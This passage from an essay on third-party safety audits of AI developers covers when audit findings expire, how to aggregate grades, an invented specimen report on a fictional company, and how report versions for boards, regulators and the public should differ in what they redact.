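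Brundage and colleagues would also let the company correct factual errors and respond to preliminary conclusions. Where appropriate, they would include the company's objections in the final record so readers can see how the auditors dealt with them. Recording objections is fairer than silently editing the text and makes improper pressure easier to notice.

### When findings expire

Assessors usually date their reports, but the date doesn't show how long the findings will hold. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that reviews of a company's safety reasoning describe one point in time and may miss later changes. The evaluators' open letter doesn't address how long findings stay valid. Brundage and colleagues propose that every certification list the conditions it depends on (such as the model version, safety settings and method of deployment) and the changes that would require a new review.

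They would also check different parts of a company at different intervals. Governance and safety culture change slowly, so a thorough review once or twice a year may be enough. A training run, release or serious incident should trigger its own review. A public service's behaviour can change at any time, so software should monitor it continuously and raise an alert when it differs from what the auditors approved.

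A single expiry date isn't enough. Suppose there is a 5% chance each week that a company makes a change that invalidates a finding. The chance that the finding still holds after 26 weeks is 0.95^26, or about 26%. A report set to expire after six months would probably be wrong before then, and readers wouldn't know when it had become wrong.

If findings expire automatically after every small update, companies may delay useful security fixes, and assessors may spend their time repeating the same tests. Brundage and colleagues caution auditors against overreacting to changes. A sensible rule might let a company correct spelling in its interface without retesting but require a new test when it gives the model another tool.

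An unfavourable finding should stay open until someone has verified that the company fixed the problem. If it lapsed with time, the company could wait instead of fixing anything. An oversight body could record which findings are still open in the public tracker that Brundage and colleagues suggest, which would show each company's policies, lead auditor and latest audit conclusions.

### Strengths that also raise risk

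A company can be very good at something that makes its models more dangerous. Accurate, varied data makes a model more capable, and a large computing cluster lets the company train the model for longer and run more copies of it. Both bring the model closer to the capability thresholds at which it needs stronger safeguards.

Growth in use alone can make a good safeguard inadequate. Suppose a filter misses one harmful request in 1,000 and people make 10,000 such requests a month, so about ten get through. If the company gains ten times as many users and harmful requests grow in proportion, the same filter lets through about 100. The company would have to cut the filter's miss rate to one in 10,000 to return to ten. If the company also releases a more capable model, each answer that gets through could do more damage.

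Assessors should therefore give safety credit for data and infrastructure only where they can tie them to a specific safeguard. Detailed data records count if staff can use them to find and remove a planted document. A biology filter counts if tests show that the finished model lacks the knowledge the filter was meant to exclude. Spare computing power counts if the company uses it to monitor its agents. Without such a link, assessors can still report these strengths, but as reasons to expect a more capable model.

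Skilled testing can also make a company look worse than its rivals. A company that works hard to draw out a model's abilities will record higher scores for dangerous capabilities than one that tries only a few simple prompts. Assessors who lowered a company's grade for those higher scores would reward careless testing. The report should credit the quality of the tests, regardless of the results.

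### Averages and weakest parts

Consider an invented developer, Example AI, with the following grades on the four-point scale that the AI Safety Index uses.

| Part | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 4.0 | Accurate, varied and well documented |
| Infrastructure | 4.0 | Large and reliable computing clusters |
| Security | 3.0 | Good protection for the weights, but nobody has tested insider attacks |
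| Testing | 3.0 | Thorough tests of the public model, but no long agent tasks |
| Release gate | 0 | Executives can override it without leaving a record |

The mean is 14 ÷ 5 = 2.8, a B−. Under a weakest-part rule, where the lowest grade decides the result, the company gets an F.

The two rules can also rank companies differently. A second invented company with 2.0 in every part would get a C under both rules, so it would rank below Example AI on the average and above it under the weakest-part rule.

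The average gives Example AI little reason to repair its gate. It could raise its average to 3.2 by improving security and testing to 4.0 each, while executives continued to override the gate in secret. Improving only the gate, from 0 to 2.0, would produce the same average. Under the weakest-part rule, only the gate improvement would raise the company's score.

The averaged grade also includes Example AI's grades for data and infrastructure, which may not reflect safety. If the assessor can't link either one to a safeguard and leaves both out, the mean of the other three grades is 2.0, a C.

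A weakest-part rule makes most sense when one failure can defeat everything else. Suppose a thief could try to steal a model's weights by any of three routes, with success rates of 1%, 1% and 50%. The average is about 17%, but a thief who knows the system will take the third route and succeed half the time, so strengthening the defenses on the other two would barely help.

Safeguards that back one another up need a different calculation. If three independent safeguards each fail 10% of the time, all three fail together once in 1,000 attempts. If one stops working completely, the combined failure rate rises to one in 100. Giving the whole set an F would exaggerate the problem, because the other two safeguards still provide real protection, but averaging the three grades could hide the tenfold increase in risk.

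Averaging is more useful for tracking a company's general effort over time, or for comparing practices that don't depend on one another. It is also less sensitive to a single mistaken grade. Suppose a company deserves a B in each of five parts, and each grade independently has a 20% chance of coming out one letter too low. The chance of at least one such error is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%, so grading the company by its weakest part would usually give it a lower grade than it deserves. With ten parts, the chance would be about 89%, so assessors using that rule could make a company look worse just by dividing its work into more parts.

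Assessors should probably publish every grade and cap the overall result only when a failed part undermines the rest. The Frontier Model Forum similarly wants reviewers to check whether a company's layers of defence prevent a single point of failure. The cap is justified for Example AI because every release goes through the gate, and good test results don't protect anyone if an executive can secretly ignore them.

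The company could reasonably object that its executives may never have used this power, and that an emergency could require a quick override. A log of overrides would address both points by recording any use of the power while still letting executives act quickly. The F applies to the current release process, which the company could improve within weeks.

### A specimen report

The following specimen puts the findings on Example AI into about half a page. The company, the assessor and all the results are invented.

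> **Overall result:** The company gets an F because executives can override the release gate, on which every release depends. Grades: data 4.0, infrastructure 4.0, security 3.0, testing 3.0, release gate 0.
>
> **Claims tested:** (1) "No model is released unless it passes our safety tests." (2) "Our filter blocks requests for help with biological weapons."
>
> **Version and dates:** We assessed Model E-4 with filter 2.1 from 8 March to 16 April 2027.
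>
> **Access and limits:** We used the model with the filter on and off, read the release policy and interviewed nine employees in private. The company refused access to its research models. This was a limited-assurance review (AAL-1), and deliberate concealment could have deceived us.
>
> **Methods:** We fixed our scoring rules in advance. Three biologists made 300 varied attempts to get past the filter.
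>
> **Strengths:** All 300 attempts failed. If they were independent, this rules out a success rate above about 1% for similar attacks, at 95% confidence. We gave no safety credit for data quality or computing capacity.
>
> **Gaps:** *Critical:* executives can override the gate without a record. *Moderate:* nobody has tested insider attacks. *Moderate:* tests omit long agent tasks.
>
> **Gate status:** The release gate failed. Claim 1 is unsupported, and we cannot tell whether anyone has used the override.
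>
> **Remaining risk:** The risk of novices using this version for biological misuse is low. The risk from internal use is unknown.
>
> **Redactions:** The company removed two passages on filter design. Neither affects our conclusions.
>
> **Funding:** The company paid a fixed fee equal to 6% of our annual income. Nobody on our team owns its shares.
>
> **Remedies:** By 31 May, the company should log every override and notify the board within 24 hours. By 31 August, it should test insider attacks and long agent tasks. We will check both.
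>
> **Expiry:** The filter finding expires on 16 October 2027, or earlier if the model, filter or available tools change. Each gap stays open until we verify that it is fixed.

A customer who saw only the B− would not know that executives could bypass the safety tests, and someone who saw only the F might wrongly conclude that the filter was useless.

### Versions for boards, regulators and the public

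Publishing the full report would let outside experts check the assessor's reasoning and find mistakes, and would make it harder for a company to hide an unwelcome result. But a full report on Example AI's filter would include the 300 attempts to get past it, which an attacker could study and improve. Publishing the test questions could also contaminate later tests.

The Canadian institute favours openness but would withhold hazardous material and details of successful attacks, according to a summary by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Companies also have commercial reasons to withhold information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives computing and training information as examples of material the company considers commercially sensitive. Anthropic would rather give evaluators deep access and have them share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public.

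This arrangement can fail if the public receives only the conclusions. *notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* uses the term "evidence-laundering" for a report in which the assessor tells readers that things look fine based on private facts. Such a report may be correct, and a trustworthy assessor's opinion has some value, but readers cannot check the reasoning for errors.

Brundage and colleagues propose different versions of the report for different readers. The board, relevant executives and, in some cases, regulators would receive the full report. Other employees and government bodies could get a lightly redacted copy. The company could publish a summary, with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair.

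Two changes would make this scheme stronger. First, the assessor should write the public summary, because a company can mislead readers through emphasis without saying anything false. Second, the safety regulator should always be able to demand the full report, because a regulator that sees only redacted findings may not know which questions to ask. Illinois gives its officials no clear right to demand the full report, while the EU's AI Office already receives companies' full model reports. Regulators that hold full reports would need good security.

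The board's copy should reach directors without management's edits. The AI Evaluator Forum letter calls for "prompt and unfiltered communication" between evaluators and boards. This would be especially important at Example AI, where the report criticises the power of the executives who might receive it first.

Every version of the report should contain the same verdict, gate status and severity ratings. The public needs to know that Example AI's executives can override the gate, but doesn't need the wording of the attacks or the design of the filter. Knowing about the override would give an attacker almost no help. If a company insists on removing something that would change a reader's conclusion, the assessor should state that the public version is not enough to judge the claim.

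The letter's signatories also want time limits on redactions. The specimen could set a date for reconsidering the two passages on filter design, for example after the company replaces that filter. Some material, such as instructions for making a weapon, would have to stay secret indefinitely. Most other redactions should need a new justification when the time limit ends.
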